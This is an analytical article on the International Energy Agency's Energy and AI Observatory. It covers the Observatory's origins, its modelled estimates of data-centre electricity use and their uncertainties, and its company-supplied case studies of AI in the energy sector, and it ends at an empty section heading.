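# The International Energy Agency's Energy and AI Observatory

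## What the Observatory is and how it began

The Energy and AI Observatory is a free website where the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes estimates of how much electricity data centres use, a map of their locations, and short accounts of how the energy industry uses AI. A data centre is a building or campus of computer servers, with the cooling and power equipment that keeps them running. Companies train and run most AI models in data centres, which also host many other online services. The IEA opened the site in June 2025, two months after publishing a long report, *Energy and AI* (2025).

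The IEA is an intergovernmental body in Paris, founded in 1974 after the 1973 oil crisis. Its work has since spread from oil to every other fuel and to electricity. The web page for the IEA's report *Powering Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 32 members, including the United States, Japan and most of western Europe. Another 20 countries, including China, India and Brazil, have looser ties. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, said in February 2026 that the 52 countries together account for more than 80% of the world's energy use.

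Many of the "IEA figures" in the news come from the agency's reports, not from the Observatory. For example, the headline number in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2030, comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, the projection in the yearly World Energy Outlook based on policies governments have already adopted or announced. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about as much as 80,000 American homes use in a year, based on the household consumption in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

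### Why nobody had the numbers

The IEA had published projections of data-centre electricity use in 2017, in a report on digitalisation, but like everyone else it lacked good measurements to start from. Data centres have only recently reached their present size in the energy system, and the agency wrote that data collection and reporting on their electricity use "remain limited". This was in a chapter of *Energy and AI* that REGlobal published in extract as *Energy for AI*. The agency estimated that China accounts for about a quarter of the world total, but "substantial data gaps" make even that estimate difficult.

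Even estimates for past years varied widely. Enlit World, a news site for the power industry, reported ranges that the IEA had collected in a mid-2024 update. Studies put data centres' share of 2022 electricity demand at 1.8% to 3.5% in the European Union and 1.3% to 4.5% in the United States. In slides from 2024, the IEA described the historical data as "quite patchy and uncertain".

AI's electricity use is hard to measure because AI models vary a great deal and there is little data on how much people use them or how much electricity each use takes. Even perfect meter readings from every data centre would not separate the electricity used for AI from that used for email or video. Any figure for AI, including the IEA's, therefore has to come from modelling.

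### From a conference to a website

The idea for the Observatory came out of the Global Conference on Energy & AI, which the IEA held at its Paris headquarters on 4 and 5 December 2024. About 500 people attended, according to the IEA, including ministers and senior officials from about 25 countries. Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA sent representatives. Those companies run or equip many of the data centres in question, so they already had much of the missing information.

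The IEA's *Chair's Summary of the High-Level Roundtable on Energy & AI* records that participants saw "several data gaps" hindering projections. They wanted common definitions, more data collection and more sharing. They also welcomed a suggestion that the IEA work on this with interested parties, partly by setting up an "Observatory on AI, Data Centres and Secure and Innovative Energy Transitions", and asked for a more extensive mapping of how AI can help run energy systems. This is the IEA's own account of a meeting it chaired, so its descriptions of what participants "welcomed" deserve some caution. The co-operation was to be "on a voluntary basis", which matters for what came later because the plan did not oblige companies to provide data.

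Birol made the plan public on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India chaired together. The project now had a shorter name, the "Observatory on Energy, AI and Data Centres". The IEA said it would launch the Observatory on 10 April, the same day as its special report on energy and AI. Jones (2025), in *AI observatory to be launched by IEA*, reported the launch date in the trade press three days after Birol's announcement.

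The report came out on 10 April as planned, but the Observatory did not open with it. The IEA wrote in its press statement that day, *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, that it would "soon launch" the Observatory. It released an AI agent alongside the report, a chat tool that answers questions about the report. A reader relying only on the February announcements would date the Observatory two months too early and would probably mistake the report and the website for a single product.

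The IEA launched the Observatory under its present name in June, on the 17th according to AI Magazine's *Timeline* (2025). Two other records are consistent with that date. The IEA dated the first datafile, a downloadable table of world and regional figures, 16 June. MLex, a news service that follows regulation, logged the agency's press release at 09:27 GMT on 18 June in *New observatory to measure AI's energy impacts, International Energy Agency says* (2025), and a short lag in listing an official statement is unsurprising. The IEA probably uploaded the data on the 16th and announced the site on the 17th. It did not explain the delay from April in either its April or its June statement.

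In the June statement, the IEA linked the site to policy making, including talks between governments and industry under Canada's G7 presidency. It said its new tools were a way to make the data accessible to a wide range of people.

### Energy for AI

The site has two tabs, "Energy for AI" and "AI for energy". The IEA had already used these phrases for the two themes of the December conference and for the programme of work it began in 2024. The "Energy for AI" tab contains the electricity estimates and the map.

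Early users described the Observatory's interactive parts in the trade press. Technology Magazine's *AI and Energy* mentions maps of data-centre capacity and power use, and illustrates them with pictures of data-centre clusters and of capacity around the world. It also quotes the IEA's admission that there are no "comprehensive global statistics on the electricity consumption of data centres", and its explanation that it uses a global model to provide estimates by region and over time instead. Jones (2025), in *IEA launches observatory to monitor AI and data centre energy demand*, found it useful that the map shows data centres alongside the power and digital infrastructure that serves them. Jones also noted that data centres cluster heavily in parts of the United States and around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin.

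In its introduction to the *Energy and AI Observatory*, the IEA promises only "regularly updated data". The consumption figures come from a model, and visitors cannot see a data centre's load change in real time. AI Magazine's timeline calls the Observatory a platform for "real-time data", which is wrong or at least far too generous.

The datafile gives a more detailed view of the model's results, covering installed capacity, load factor, electricity consumption and power usage effectiveness for the world and for regions. Its download page has the same title as the report, *Energy and AI* (2025), which can add to the confusion between the agency's products.

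Installed capacity is the most power that a set of data centres can draw with its existing equipment. The usual units are the megawatt (a thousand kilowatts) and the gigawatt (a thousand megawatts). According to the IEA's topic page *Artificial intelligence*, traditional data centres have capacities of 10 to 25 megawatts, while a very large one for AI can exceed 100. An AI-focused data centre, which the IEA also calls "AI-optimised", is one built mainly to train or run AI models.

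Capacity alone does not give consumption, because data centres seldom draw all the power they could. The load factor closes the gap. It is the average power drawn over a year, as a share of installed capacity. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

electricity used in a year = installed capacity × load factor × 8,760 hours

An imaginary 100-megawatt data centre with a load factor of 50% would draw 50 megawatts on average and use 438,000 megawatt-hours (0.438 TWh) a year. At a load factor of 80%, it would use about 0.7 TWh. This is why readers cannot tell much about electricity use from a press release about a "one-gigawatt campus". Such a campus would use at most 8.76 TWh a year, which would require running at full power all the time.

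Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment alone. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity reached the computers. If the imaginary data centre above has a PUE of 1.25, its computing equipment uses 0.35 TWh of the 0.438, and the rest goes on cooling, lighting and losses. Cooling accounts for most of the difference between efficient and inefficient sites. The IEA estimates that it takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient "hyperscale" data centre, the kind that the largest cloud companies run, and over 30% in a less efficient one that an ordinary firm runs for itself. A cooling share of 30% means a PUE of at least 1.43, since at most 70% of the electricity can reach the computers.

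PUE doesn't measure how efficiently the computers do their work or how much work they do, so a company can improve its PUE every year while its electricity bill rises.

### AI for energy

The other tab holds the case studies, each of which briefly describes one use of AI in the energy sector. The IEA issued a public call for submissions and announced 20 case studies at the launch, though Technology Magazine counted 19. They cover buildings, industry, transport and power supply, and each has its own page.

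The IEA develops and maintains the whole site, and partners in the energy and technology industries contribute data and what the agency calls "insights". It is fairly clear that the companies supply the material for the case studies and the IEA condenses it. Google and IBM were among the first contributors, and both said so publicly. Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, told Technology Magazine she was "delighted" that the site featured two of the company's AI tools. It is harder to tell from outside who contributed what to the "Energy for AI" side. The IEA thanks its partners collectively in the site's introduction and does not say there which company supplied which figure.

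### What the IEA said it would do next

After the launch, the agency set out its plans for the next twelve months in a short paper, *IEA Activities on Energy and AI, 2025-2026*. Three of the commitments in it concern the Observatory. Much of the paper covers other work, such as a special report on AI and energy security, meetings between governments and industry, and work on the shortage of AI skills in energy companies.

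The IEA promised to keep gathering and publishing the latest data on the "pipeline" of data-centre projects, meaning those planned or under construction, including their likely power demand and energy use. This may be the most useful thing such a site could offer. A data centre can be running two or three years after its owners decide to build it, while new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years, so a grid planner who first hears of a project when it applies for a connection is hearing of it late. Pipeline data is also among the hardest things to provide well. In the same paper, the agency concedes that the data "remains patchy" and that the queues for grid connections are often convoluted. Developers' plans also change, and some projects never get built.

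The IEA also promised to "increase the granularity" of the Observatory's data. The paper does not specify what finer detail would be added. It could mean figures for single countries where the Observatory had given only regional ones, for types of data centre, or for individual data centres, each of which would serve different users. The agency did not commit to an update schedule either, so the next section can examine whether finer data arrived, but there is no deadline to judge it against.

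The IEA's most clearly dated commitment was to conduct a "comprehensive survey on AI Uptake in the Energy Sector" in 2026, in collaboration with industry, and use it to add new case studies to the Observatory. The original call for submissions was likely to attract companies with a success to report. A survey could correct for that, depending on whom the agency asks and whether it publishes the disappointing answers along with the good ones.

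The IEA wrote that it wanted to learn about barriers as well as benefits, but also to "reduce hesitancy" about adopting AI in energy systems and support its uptake. An agency can pursue both aims honestly, but there is some reason for caution because a collection of examples that exists partly to encourage adoption is not a neutral sample of what happens when energy companies try AI.

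## Estimates of data-centre electricity use and the map of sites

Very few governments make data centres report their electricity use, so the IEA starts from sales of computer equipment and estimates how many servers are running, how much power they draw and how much more is used to cool them. The agency described this method in an annex to its April 2025 report. Its second report on the subject, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), repeated the method with only small changes.

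### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American research centre, has developed the approach over the past two decades. The main input is the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year, which the IEA takes from the market-research firm IDC and checks against several other sources. The IEA then estimates how many servers are still in use, based on assumptions about how long they last. It estimates storage equipment from shipments of drives, and network equipment from the number of ports on the servers.

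The next step is to work out how much power this equipment draws. A server uses electricity even when it has nothing to do, so the IEA splits its consumption into a fixed part and a part that rises with work:

average power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation rate

The utilisation rate is the share of a server's computing resources in use over a period. An imaginary server that draws 350 watts when idle and 1,000 at most would draw 675 watts at 50% utilisation, which is about the highest rate in hyperscale data centres. At 20%, which is above the average in small company data centres, it would draw 480 watts. It would then do 40% as much work as at 50% utilisation but use 71% as much power. This difference is a large part of why moving work from company server rooms to the cloud held down electricity use in the 2010s.

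The IEA then adds up the electricity used by servers, storage and network equipment and multiplies it by power usage effectiveness (PUE) to cover cooling, lighting and power supply. It does this separately for each region and for three types of data centre: hyperscale, enterprise (which firms run for themselves) and colocation (where customers rent space or equipment). PUE varies with the type of data centre and the climate. The published total is the sum of these estimates.

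Two steps in the IEA's method look weaker than the rest. The IEA divides the world's servers among regions using IDC's regional breakdown, an index of how digital each economy is, and data on market revenues. It also takes most of its assumptions about servers, including lifetimes and utilisation rates, from American estimates. If Chinese operators use their servers more heavily or keep them longer than American operators do, the model will largely fail to reflect the difference.

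### A worked example

The load factor does not appear in the IEA's equations. It is apparently a ratio that the agency calculates from the results, but it gives outsiders a quick way to check a figure, provided that they know what "capacity" means. The IEA publishes two versions. Installed IT capacity covers the computing equipment alone and came to 68 gigawatts worldwide in 2024. Total installed capacity includes cooling and other supporting equipment, and came to 97 gigawatts. With the world load factor of 49%:

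97 GW × 0.49 × 8,760 hours ≈ 416,000 gigawatt-hours, or 416 TWh

This matches the IEA's own total. The 97 gigawatts already include cooling, so multiplying by the world PUE of 1.41 would count it twice and give 587 TWh. A calculation that starts from IT capacity should include PUE, and 68 × 0.49 × 8,760 × 1.41 gives about 412 TWh. The difference is due to rounding.

The same figures by type of data centre, for 2024:

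| Type | IT capacity (GW) | Total capacity (GW) | Load factor | PUE | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 31 | 36 | 53% | 1.14 | 166 |
| Colocation and service provider | 23 | 35 | 48% | 1.53 | 144 |
| Enterprise | 14 | 27 | 45% | 1.92 | 106 |
| World | 68 | 97 | 49% | 1.41 | 416 |

Enterprise data centres have about a fifth of all data-centre computing capacity but use a quarter of the electricity. Nearly half of the electricity they use does not reach their computers.

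### What the datafile covers

The figures here come from tables in the annexes to the two reports. The tables cover the same four measures as the datafile, with rows for the world, North America, Central and South America, Europe, Africa, the Middle East and Asia Pacific. The United States and China are the only countries with their own rows.

The IEA estimates that data centres used 416 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2024, which its text rounds to "around 415". Data centres in the United States used 183 TWh and those in China used 102 TWh, usually rounded to 180 and 100. Europe's used 68 TWh, while Africa's and the Middle East's used about 1.5 TWh each. Data centres accounted for more than 4% of electricity use in the United States, slightly less than 2% in Europe and 1.1% in China.

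The table has no row for Eurasia, the IEA's grouping of Russia, the Caucasus and Central Asia. Subtracting the other regions from the world total leaves about 6 TWh for Eurasia, though rounding could change that by a TWh or two. The text of the agency's 2025 report gives estimates for some other countries, with less than 20 TWh for Japan and about 9 TWh for India.

The Observatory's interactive tools probably don't give consumption figures for many more countries. In its June 2025 launch notice, the IEA said they show electricity consumption and digital infrastructure "by region", and the trade press repeated this without mentioning figures for more countries. A reader who wants a number for Germany or Brazil will probably need another source. The IEA has since promised more detailed data, however.

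There is no row for AI either. Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026), a chart built on the IEA's figures, includes a warning that the data do not allow a separate estimate for AI. As a substitute, the IEA's 2025 report gives the electricity used by "accelerated" servers, which contain the specialised chips that most AI runs on. These servers used 24% of server electricity and 15% of all data-centre electricity in 2024. The IEA calls this an imperfect proxy, since some AI runs on ordinary servers and some accelerated servers do other scientific work.

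In the 2026 report the agency switched to a different measure, the electricity used by AI-focused data centres. Spencer and Singh expect this to more than triple between 2025 and 2030, to around 465 TWh, which implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025. They also put growth in 2025 at 50%, so the 2024 figure would be about 100 TWh, or 24% of all data-centre electricity use. AI's share in 2024 is therefore 15% or 24%, depending on the measure. Most of the gap is probably because only the higher figure includes the cooling, storage and networks that serve the AI chips.

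### The two datafiles compared

The IEA released its first datafile on 16 June 2025 and a second on 16 April 2026. The second has its own download page, IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), and the agency labels both files "latest". Someone who follows an old link will therefore get the 2025 edition with no warning that a newer one exists.

The new edition adds 2025 and drops 2020. Electricity use in TWh compares as follows:

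| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2024 | 416 | 416 |
| United States, 2024 | 183 | 183 |
| China, 2024 | 102 | 102 |
| World, 2025 | – | 485 |
| United States, 2025 | – | 224 |
| China, 2025 | – | 117 |
| World, 2030, Base Case | 946 | 945 |
| World, 2030, Lift-Off Case | 1,264 | 1,008 |
| World, 2030, High Efficiency Case | 792 | 868 |
| World, 2030, Headwinds Case | 669 | 833 |

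The IEA barely changed its estimates for past years. The world figure for 2023 went from 361 to 360 TWh, and those for the United States and China stayed the same. The only noticeable revision is to Central and South America, where the 2024 figure fell from 1.7 to 1.4 TWh. The agency added databases of data-centre projects to the sources it uses to divide capacity among regions, which may explain this change.

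The 2026 figures for data centres' share of global electricity use seem slightly inconsistent. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. If their share was 1.5% in 2024, it should have risen to about 1.7% in 2025 (1.5 × 1.17 ÷ 1.03). But Spencer and Singh give "slightly more than 1.5%" in one chapter and 1.5% in another. The 2024 figure was not revised down, so a revision can't explain the difference.

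Rounding does not quite explain the difference, because even if the 2024 share was really 1.45%, the 2025 share would be 1.65%. The lower figure also conflicts with the IEA's projections. If 485 TWh were exactly 1.5% of the total, the world would have used about 32,300 TWh in 2025. But the agency's 2025 report projects that 945 TWh will be just under 3% of the total in 2030, which implies a little over 31,500 TWh. Global demand would then not grow for five years, which the IEA does not expect. The agency may have divided by a broader total, such as all electricity generated, before losses in the grid. More likely, "slightly more than 1.5%" is loose wording for 1.7%, and the plain 1.5% was carried over from the year before. For 2025, 1.7% is the better figure.

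### The projection for 2030

The IEA put data-centre electricity use in 2030 at 945 TWh in April 2025, 950 TWh in April 2026 and about 1,000 TWh in November 2026. The change from 945 to 950 came from different rounding in the IEA's prose, and the figure in its tables fell by 1 TWh. News stories can give the impression that the IEA raised its projection both times.

The second increase, from 950 to roughly 1,000, is harder to judge because the scenario changed. The 945 and 950 figures belong to the Base Case, which the IEA built for its reports on energy and AI, mainly from the computer industry's forecasts of server shipments. The figure of roughly 1,000 that Euronews reported comes from the World Energy Outlook 2026, where the projection is part of a model of the whole energy system. The IEA sets out the assumptions in a separate chapter, *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026). The two exercises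 have much in common, since the agency already builds data-centre demand into the Outlook's scenarios. Some of the increase may well be an upward revision after seven more months of heavy investment, but readers can't treat the whole difference as a revision.

The Base Case stayed the same over a year in which AI growth sped up. Large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned 75% more for 2026. Spencer and Singh argue that physical shortages offset this growth for now. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines around five, and a grid connection can take five to ten. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and analysts cited by the IEA think factories can make enough for at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. The Base Case includes about 20 gigawatts of accelerated servers a year by 2030, which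 is already fairly close to that limit.

The IEA narrowed the range around the Base Case for the same reasons. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and the industry clears its bottlenecks; in the Headwinds Case, adoption is slower and investors pull back; in the High Efficiency Case, demand matches the Base Case but hardware and software improve more. These cases now span 833 to 1,008 TWh in 2030, compared with 669 to 1,264 TWh a year ago. The IEA lowered the upper end because of the shortages and raised the lower end because so much is already under construction. The November figure is at the upper edge of this new range, only seven months after the agency published it, which suggests that the IEA narrowed the range too much.

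The range for 2035 is still wide, at 942 to 1,637 TWh, and the agency treats those numbers as exploratory. Spencer and Singh write that the Headwinds and High Efficiency cases "remain largely unchanged" from 2025. That is fair for High Efficiency, whose 2035 figure rose from 972 to 1,013 TWh, but not for Headwinds, whose figure rose by a third, from 707 to 942 TWh. In the 2025 version of Headwinds, which assumed a disappointing decade for AI, electricity use levelled off at around 700 TWh. In the 2026 version, electricity use nearly doubles from its 2025 level.

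### The map and the satellite tracking

Data centres use under 2% of the world's electricity but as much as 20–30% in the states and metropolitan areas where they cluster, so a world total is a poor guide to whether a particular grid can cope. In Alberta, Canada, developers asked for 16 gigawatts of connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator responded with a temporary cap of 1.2 gigawatts. The Observatory's map is useful because it shows where such problems are likely. According to IEA text on the site, quoted by Technology Magazine, data centres tend to keep clustering in the same places because the infrastructure, policies and skilled workers that made the leading markets successful continue to attract new projects.

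Spencer and Singh count a group of data centres as a cluster if it has at least 500 megawatts of designed capacity within a radius of 100 kilometres. They find that about 60% of the world's capacity is in clusters. The share will pass 65% when the sites now under construction open, and 70% if developers build everything they have announced. In Virginia, nearly all new capacity will extend the existing cluster, while in Texas most of it will form new ones.

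Designed capacity is what a building could support if it were full of servers, and many are not full. Planned projects are an even weaker guide to electricity use. The queue of large users waiting to connect to the Texas grid, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The highest demand ever recorded in the state is 85 gigawatts, so most of the projects in the queue will presumably never be built.

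The IEA used satellite images, which show what developers have actually built, to follow 21 very large AI-focused data centres in the United States with planned capacities from 600 megawatts to 5 gigawatts. Their floor space and estimated capacity tripled in 18 months, bringing total estimated capacity to more than 6 gigawatts. Nineteen of the 21 sites are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. This is evidence against the idea that AI data centres will move to remote places with spare power because they can work further from their users.

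The IEA uses satellite images to estimate each site's capacity from its finished floor space. This method cannot distinguish a completed but empty hall from a full one, so the estimates are best treated as an early warning of electricity use, not a measurement of it. The tracking covers only 21 sites in one country.

The satellite tracking seems to belong to the 2026 report, not the Observatory. The IEA presents it as part of the report's findings and did not mention satellites when it launched the website. It does not suggest in either place that the Observatory's map uses the results, so the report is the appropriate source to cite for the tracking.

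### How the estimates compare with others

The IEA's *Electricity 2024*, quoted at length in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), estimated that American data centres used around 200 TWh in 2022. The datafile gives lower figures for later years, 154 TWh in 2023 and 183 TWh in 2024. The difference evidently reflects a change in method rather than a fall in consumption, since the IEA estimates growth of about 12% a year over the decade to 2024. The change lowered its estimate of the recent past by at least a quarter.

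The gap for China is much larger. In the same extract, the IEA cites a forecast by China's State Grid Energy Research Institute that demand from data centres will double between 2020 and 2030, to 400 TWh. That implies 200 TWh in 2020, but the IEA's modelled figure for that year is 62 TWh. Errors in server counts are unlikely to produce a threefold difference, so the institute is probably counting facilities that the IEA leaves out, though this is a guess. Given the gaps in the Chinese data, the IEA's 2024 figure for China, 102 TWh, is the least reliable of its figures for the large regions.

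Companies' own disclosures come closest to measured electricity use. The IEA adds up the data-centre electricity of Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets 110 TWh for 2024, 20% more than the year before. This total is partly an estimate, because the agency inferred Amazon's share from its water use. In the model, all hyperscale data centres used 166 TWh in 2024, up 12%. The two totals are compatible because other companies also run hyperscale sites. The difference in growth rates is weak evidence that the model may lag behind rapid growth at the largest companies.

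The 2025 report also compares many published estimates for 2023, using data from the researchers George Kamiya and Vlad Coroamă. The estimates vary widely, but the IEA writes that careful combinations of several sources broadly converge on figures like its own. This is reasonable support for the model, but it is not an independent check, because Kamiya contributed to the analysis and drafting of the IEA's report and Coroamă reviewed it.

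Outsiders also can't rerun the calculation, because the data on server shipments come from commercial databases that the IEA describes as expensive, and the datafile contains results without the inputs. Under the heading "All historical data are estimates, not measurements", the agency acknowledges inconsistent definitions, poor data on PUE and load factors, and scarce figures on AI servers. It also says that most operators do not report their data centres' electricity use separately.

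The IEA is less candid in its tables, which give several cases for 2030 but a single number for each past year, though past use is also uncertain. If the world load factor in 2024 was 44% or 54% instead of 49%, the same 97 gigawatts would have used 374 or 459 TWh. The difference of 85 TWh is more than the IEA's estimate for the whole of Europe.

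## Case studies of AI in the energy sector

Nearly all the numbers in the Observatory's "AI for energy" case studies come from the organisations that built or bought the AI systems. This part of the Observatory is not based on a model.

### How the IEA collected the cases

The IEA invited the public to submit examples of "current best practices", then selected from the submissions and condensed them itself. It didn't say in its launch notice how many it received or how it chose among them, so outsiders can't tell how strict the selection was.

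The Observatory probably launched with 20 case studies, as the agency says, rather than the 19 reported by Technology Magazine. The IEA's *Casebook on AI in Energy*, produced with the Indian government in February 2026, summarizes all 20 cases on the Observatory: three on energy supply, seven on power generation and grids, seven on energy use and three on research into new materials. The magazine may have miscounted, or one page may have been published late.

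A typical entry describes a problem, explains why older methods handle it badly, and then gives the organisation's solution and a few results. For example, Iberdrola, a Spanish utility, has trouble repairing offshore wind turbines because of bad weather and a shortage of vessels. It installed software that looks for early signs of failure in sensor data, and reports savings of €6.3 million over four years at two wind farms. Most entries describe systems in use, but the three on new materials describe laboratory and computer research. The IEA also contributed an entry on its own project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to map electricity access in Africa.

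When Birol announced the Observatory in February 2025, he said it would also track new AI applications across the energy sector, as Jones reported. On the website, this tracking appears to consist only of collecting case studies. Real tracking would mean repeating the same measurement over time, such as the share of utilities that use AI for maintenance. The IEA publishes some figures of this kind in its reports instead. *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, a chapter of the IEA's April 2025 report, found that about 1% of energy patents mention AI and that 2.3% of energy start-ups offer something based on AI, compared with 7% in the life sciences.

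### Hitachi Energy's price forecasts

Hitachi Energy, which makes grid equipment and software, had six teams try more than ten algorithms for forecasting electricity prices. They used data from the market operators in California (CAISO), the central United States (MISO) and Australia (AEMO). The company reports an accuracy of 87% for local wholesale prices in California, 93% for those in the MISO market, and 86% for MISO's ancillary services, such as reserve power that keeps the grid stable. The case study compares these results with an industry expectation of 75% for hourly, real-time prices in American markets.

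An accuracy percentage for price forecasts means little unless the forecaster explains how it measured the error. The IEA doesn't do so in its summary, and neither does Hitachi Energy's *Nostradamus AI Energy Forecasting Software Solution*, the sales page for the resulting product. One common method is to calculate the average error as a percentage of the actual price and subtract it from 100%. If the forecast is $45 and the actual price is $40, the error is 12.5% and the accuracy is 87.5%. But wholesale prices in California often fall close to zero on sunny days, and a forecast of $5 when the price is $1 has an error of 400%. Forecasters may leave such hours out or divide by an average price instead, and each choice gives a different score. The score also depends on whether they forecast an hour or a day ahead.

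The 75% benchmark may also come from the seller. Bret Toplyn, a product manager at Hitachi Energy, gives an industry target of 70–80% for price forecasts in Latitude Media's *How Hitachi Energy's AI-backed energy forecasting tool keeps up with the market*. The comparison is worthless unless the 75% and the 87% use the same measure. If they do, the average error fell from 25% to 13%, which is impressive. The company also advertises a 20% improvement over "typical industry metrics", but only one of its three results, the 93%, is that far above 75%. The IEA's summary has no result for Australia.

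Another entry covers DeepIQ, a company that uses AI to look for minerals. DeepIQ reports that its system correctly flags 97.6% of sites with a deposit and wrongly flags 20% of those without one. If one site in a thousand has a deposit, then among 100,000 sites the system would find about 98 of the 100 deposits but also wrongly flag nearly 20,000 other sites, so only about one flagged site in 200 would contain a deposit. That could still save a mining company a great deal of work, but the 97.6% figure alone would lead readers to expect far fewer false alarms.

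### Schools in Stockholm and a campus in Pune

SISAB, which owns more than 600 school and preschool buildings in Stockholm, uses an AI service from Schneider Electric to control heating and ventilation. The service takes data from nearly 10,000 sensors and adjusts the settings every 15 minutes. According to the case study, district heating use (heat piped in from central plants) fell by 3% and electricity use by 9% between 2019 and 2023.

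These figures come from *AI-Powered HVAC in Educational Buildings* (Paccou and Roussilhe, 2024), a study published by Schneider Electric. The study examined 87 properties, but the IEA's summary omits that number, so readers could easily assume that the savings apply to all 600 buildings. Electricity use at the 87 properties fell from 39,489 to 35,962 megawatt-hours and heating from 76,586 to 74,198. Paccou works for Schneider Electric, while Roussilhe is an independent researcher who checked the study's assumptions.

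The comparison of 2019 with 2023 is weak because energy use could have changed for other reasons. The pandemic changed how schools used and ventilated their buildings, the energy crisis gave every building owner in Europe a reason to save, and the weather differs from year to year. The IEA doesn't mention correcting for these factors or comparing the results with similar schools that lacked the system. A 3% fall in heating is small enough that a mild winter alone could produce it.

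Schneider Electric's earlier *Using AI to Optimize HVAC Systems in Buildings* had reported much better results, with savings of 15% for electricity and 4% for heating after about five months in 624 buildings. The drop from 15% to 9% is a reason to distrust results from a single season, though it doesn't prove that the savings faded, because the two studies cover different groups of buildings. The IEA deserves some credit for publishing the later, lower figures.

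The Observatory's case study from India also gives a lower figure than another source. In it, Infosys, an IT company, reports that AI improved energy efficiency by 7% within six months on its campus in Pune, where over 30,000 people work. *An AI-first approach to a cleaner, greener mega campus*, an article that Infosys supplied to the Norwegian energy conference ONS, gives the improvement over six months as "greater than 10%". The company may have measured different things, or the IEA may have asked for a more careful number.

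Even a sound result may not apply elsewhere. Paccou and Roussilhe estimate that the Stockholm system would save seven times as much carbon in Boston.

### Forecasts for 102 countries and for Chile's grid

IBM and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) built a model that forecasts electricity access up to 2030 in 102 countries of the Global South. Its inputs include population density, existing power lines, terrain and satellite images of lights at night. Governments and investors can use the forecasts to find places the grid is unlikely to reach.

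The IEA's summary gives no measure of the forecasts' accuracy. Nobody can fully check a forecast for 2030 yet, but IBM could have tested the model on past data. The only outcome in the summary is UNDP's prediction that the work will directly benefit more than 600,000 people, far fewer than the 500 million for whom UNDP has pledged to expand access to clean and affordable energy. The case shows that the tool exists and that a large agency takes it seriously.

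In Chile, Google DeepMind and Tapestry, a grid project at Google's parent company, adapted an AI weather model to forecast wind speeds for the national grid operator. The new forecasts are "up to 15%" more accurate than previous industry standards. "Up to" normally refers to the best result, and the IEA doesn't give the average. Grid operators care more about power than wind speed. Over much of a turbine's working range, output rises roughly with the cube of wind speed, so a forecast that is 10% too high for speed is about 33% too high for power. Better wind forecasts are therefore useful, but the 15% figure can't be read as a 15% improvement in power forecasts or a 15% saving for the operator.

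The claim also became stronger when it was repeated. In the casebook, the IEA wrote that the model was "enabling" better grid management and less curtailment (switching off wind farms when the grid can't take their power). Two months later, Spencer and Singh wrote that it "has led to" these benefits, citing the Observatory's case study but giving no figures for curtailment before and after. The benefits may well be real by now, but the case study gives a figure for forecast accuracy, not a measured reduction in curtailment.

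### The satellite that stopped working

One of the two Google cases combines an AI-made map of the world's oil and gas sites with measurements from MethaneSAT, a satellite that could detect leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. MethaneSAT's operators lost contact with it on 20 June 2025, soon after the case study appeared with the Observatory's opening on about 17 June. At the start of July they announced that the satellite had lost power and was probably beyond recovery. Johnson (2025) relayed the news in *MethaneSAT update, July 2025* for the New Zealand Space Agency, a partner in the mission. The MethaneSAT team ended the mission after nearly 400 attempts to reach the satellite. Its investigation traced the failure to either the flight computer or the power system but couldn't find the root cause.

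There is no sign that the IEA changed the entry. When it summarised the case for the casebook in February 2026, it still wrote that MethaneSAT "operates" and covers areas with 80% of the world's oil and gas production, and it did not mention the loss. The chapter opens with a general note that its contents are "current as of June 2025", which is accurate, but readers could not learn from it that the satellite has been lost.

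The operators continued to process the data they already had, and Google has since moved to another instrument, NASA's EMIT. *A new deep learning model maps global methane emissions from space* (Batchu, 2026) describes an AI model that Google built with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The model uses EMIT and detects 50% more methane plumes than human experts do. An updated case study could report this progress, which makes the old one harder to excuse.

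### From single cases to $110 billion a year

The case studies are decent evidence that a use of AI exists and that its makers measured some result, but they don't show what results are typical, because companies seldom volunteer their failures. It is also often impossible to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal reports recovering 49% more waste gas at a plant in northern Spain, but it spent about $5.4 million on new burners and boilers as well as AI. Waymo reports that its electric driverless taxis helped riders avoid more than 6,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. That figure depends on how those riders would otherwise have travelled, which for some would presumably have been by bus.

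The IEA's reports contain much larger estimates. The best known is a saving of up to $110 billion a year by 2035, which covers only the operation and maintenance of power plants, through lower costs and avoided fuel use. For energy use in industry, transport and buildings, Spencer and Singh give a potential saving of 13.5 exajoules in 2035, about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use today. This is roughly four times the electricity that data centres use in 2030 in the Base Case.

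That comparison makes AI look better than it should, because the Base Case is a projection and the savings are only potential. The savings come from the IEA's Widespread Adoption Case, which assumes that energy companies overcome many of the present barriers. The IEA allows for some limits, such as poor digital infrastructure in some regions. But it made the estimate by scaling up results from real-world case studies, so the total is likely to be too high if the published cases are better than average. The estimate also has a large error in the other direction, because it leaves out every application that didn't yet exist in early 2025. The IEA says that benefits such as lower costs and better reliability are hard to quantify beyond individual cases.

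### The Indian casebook and the missing survey

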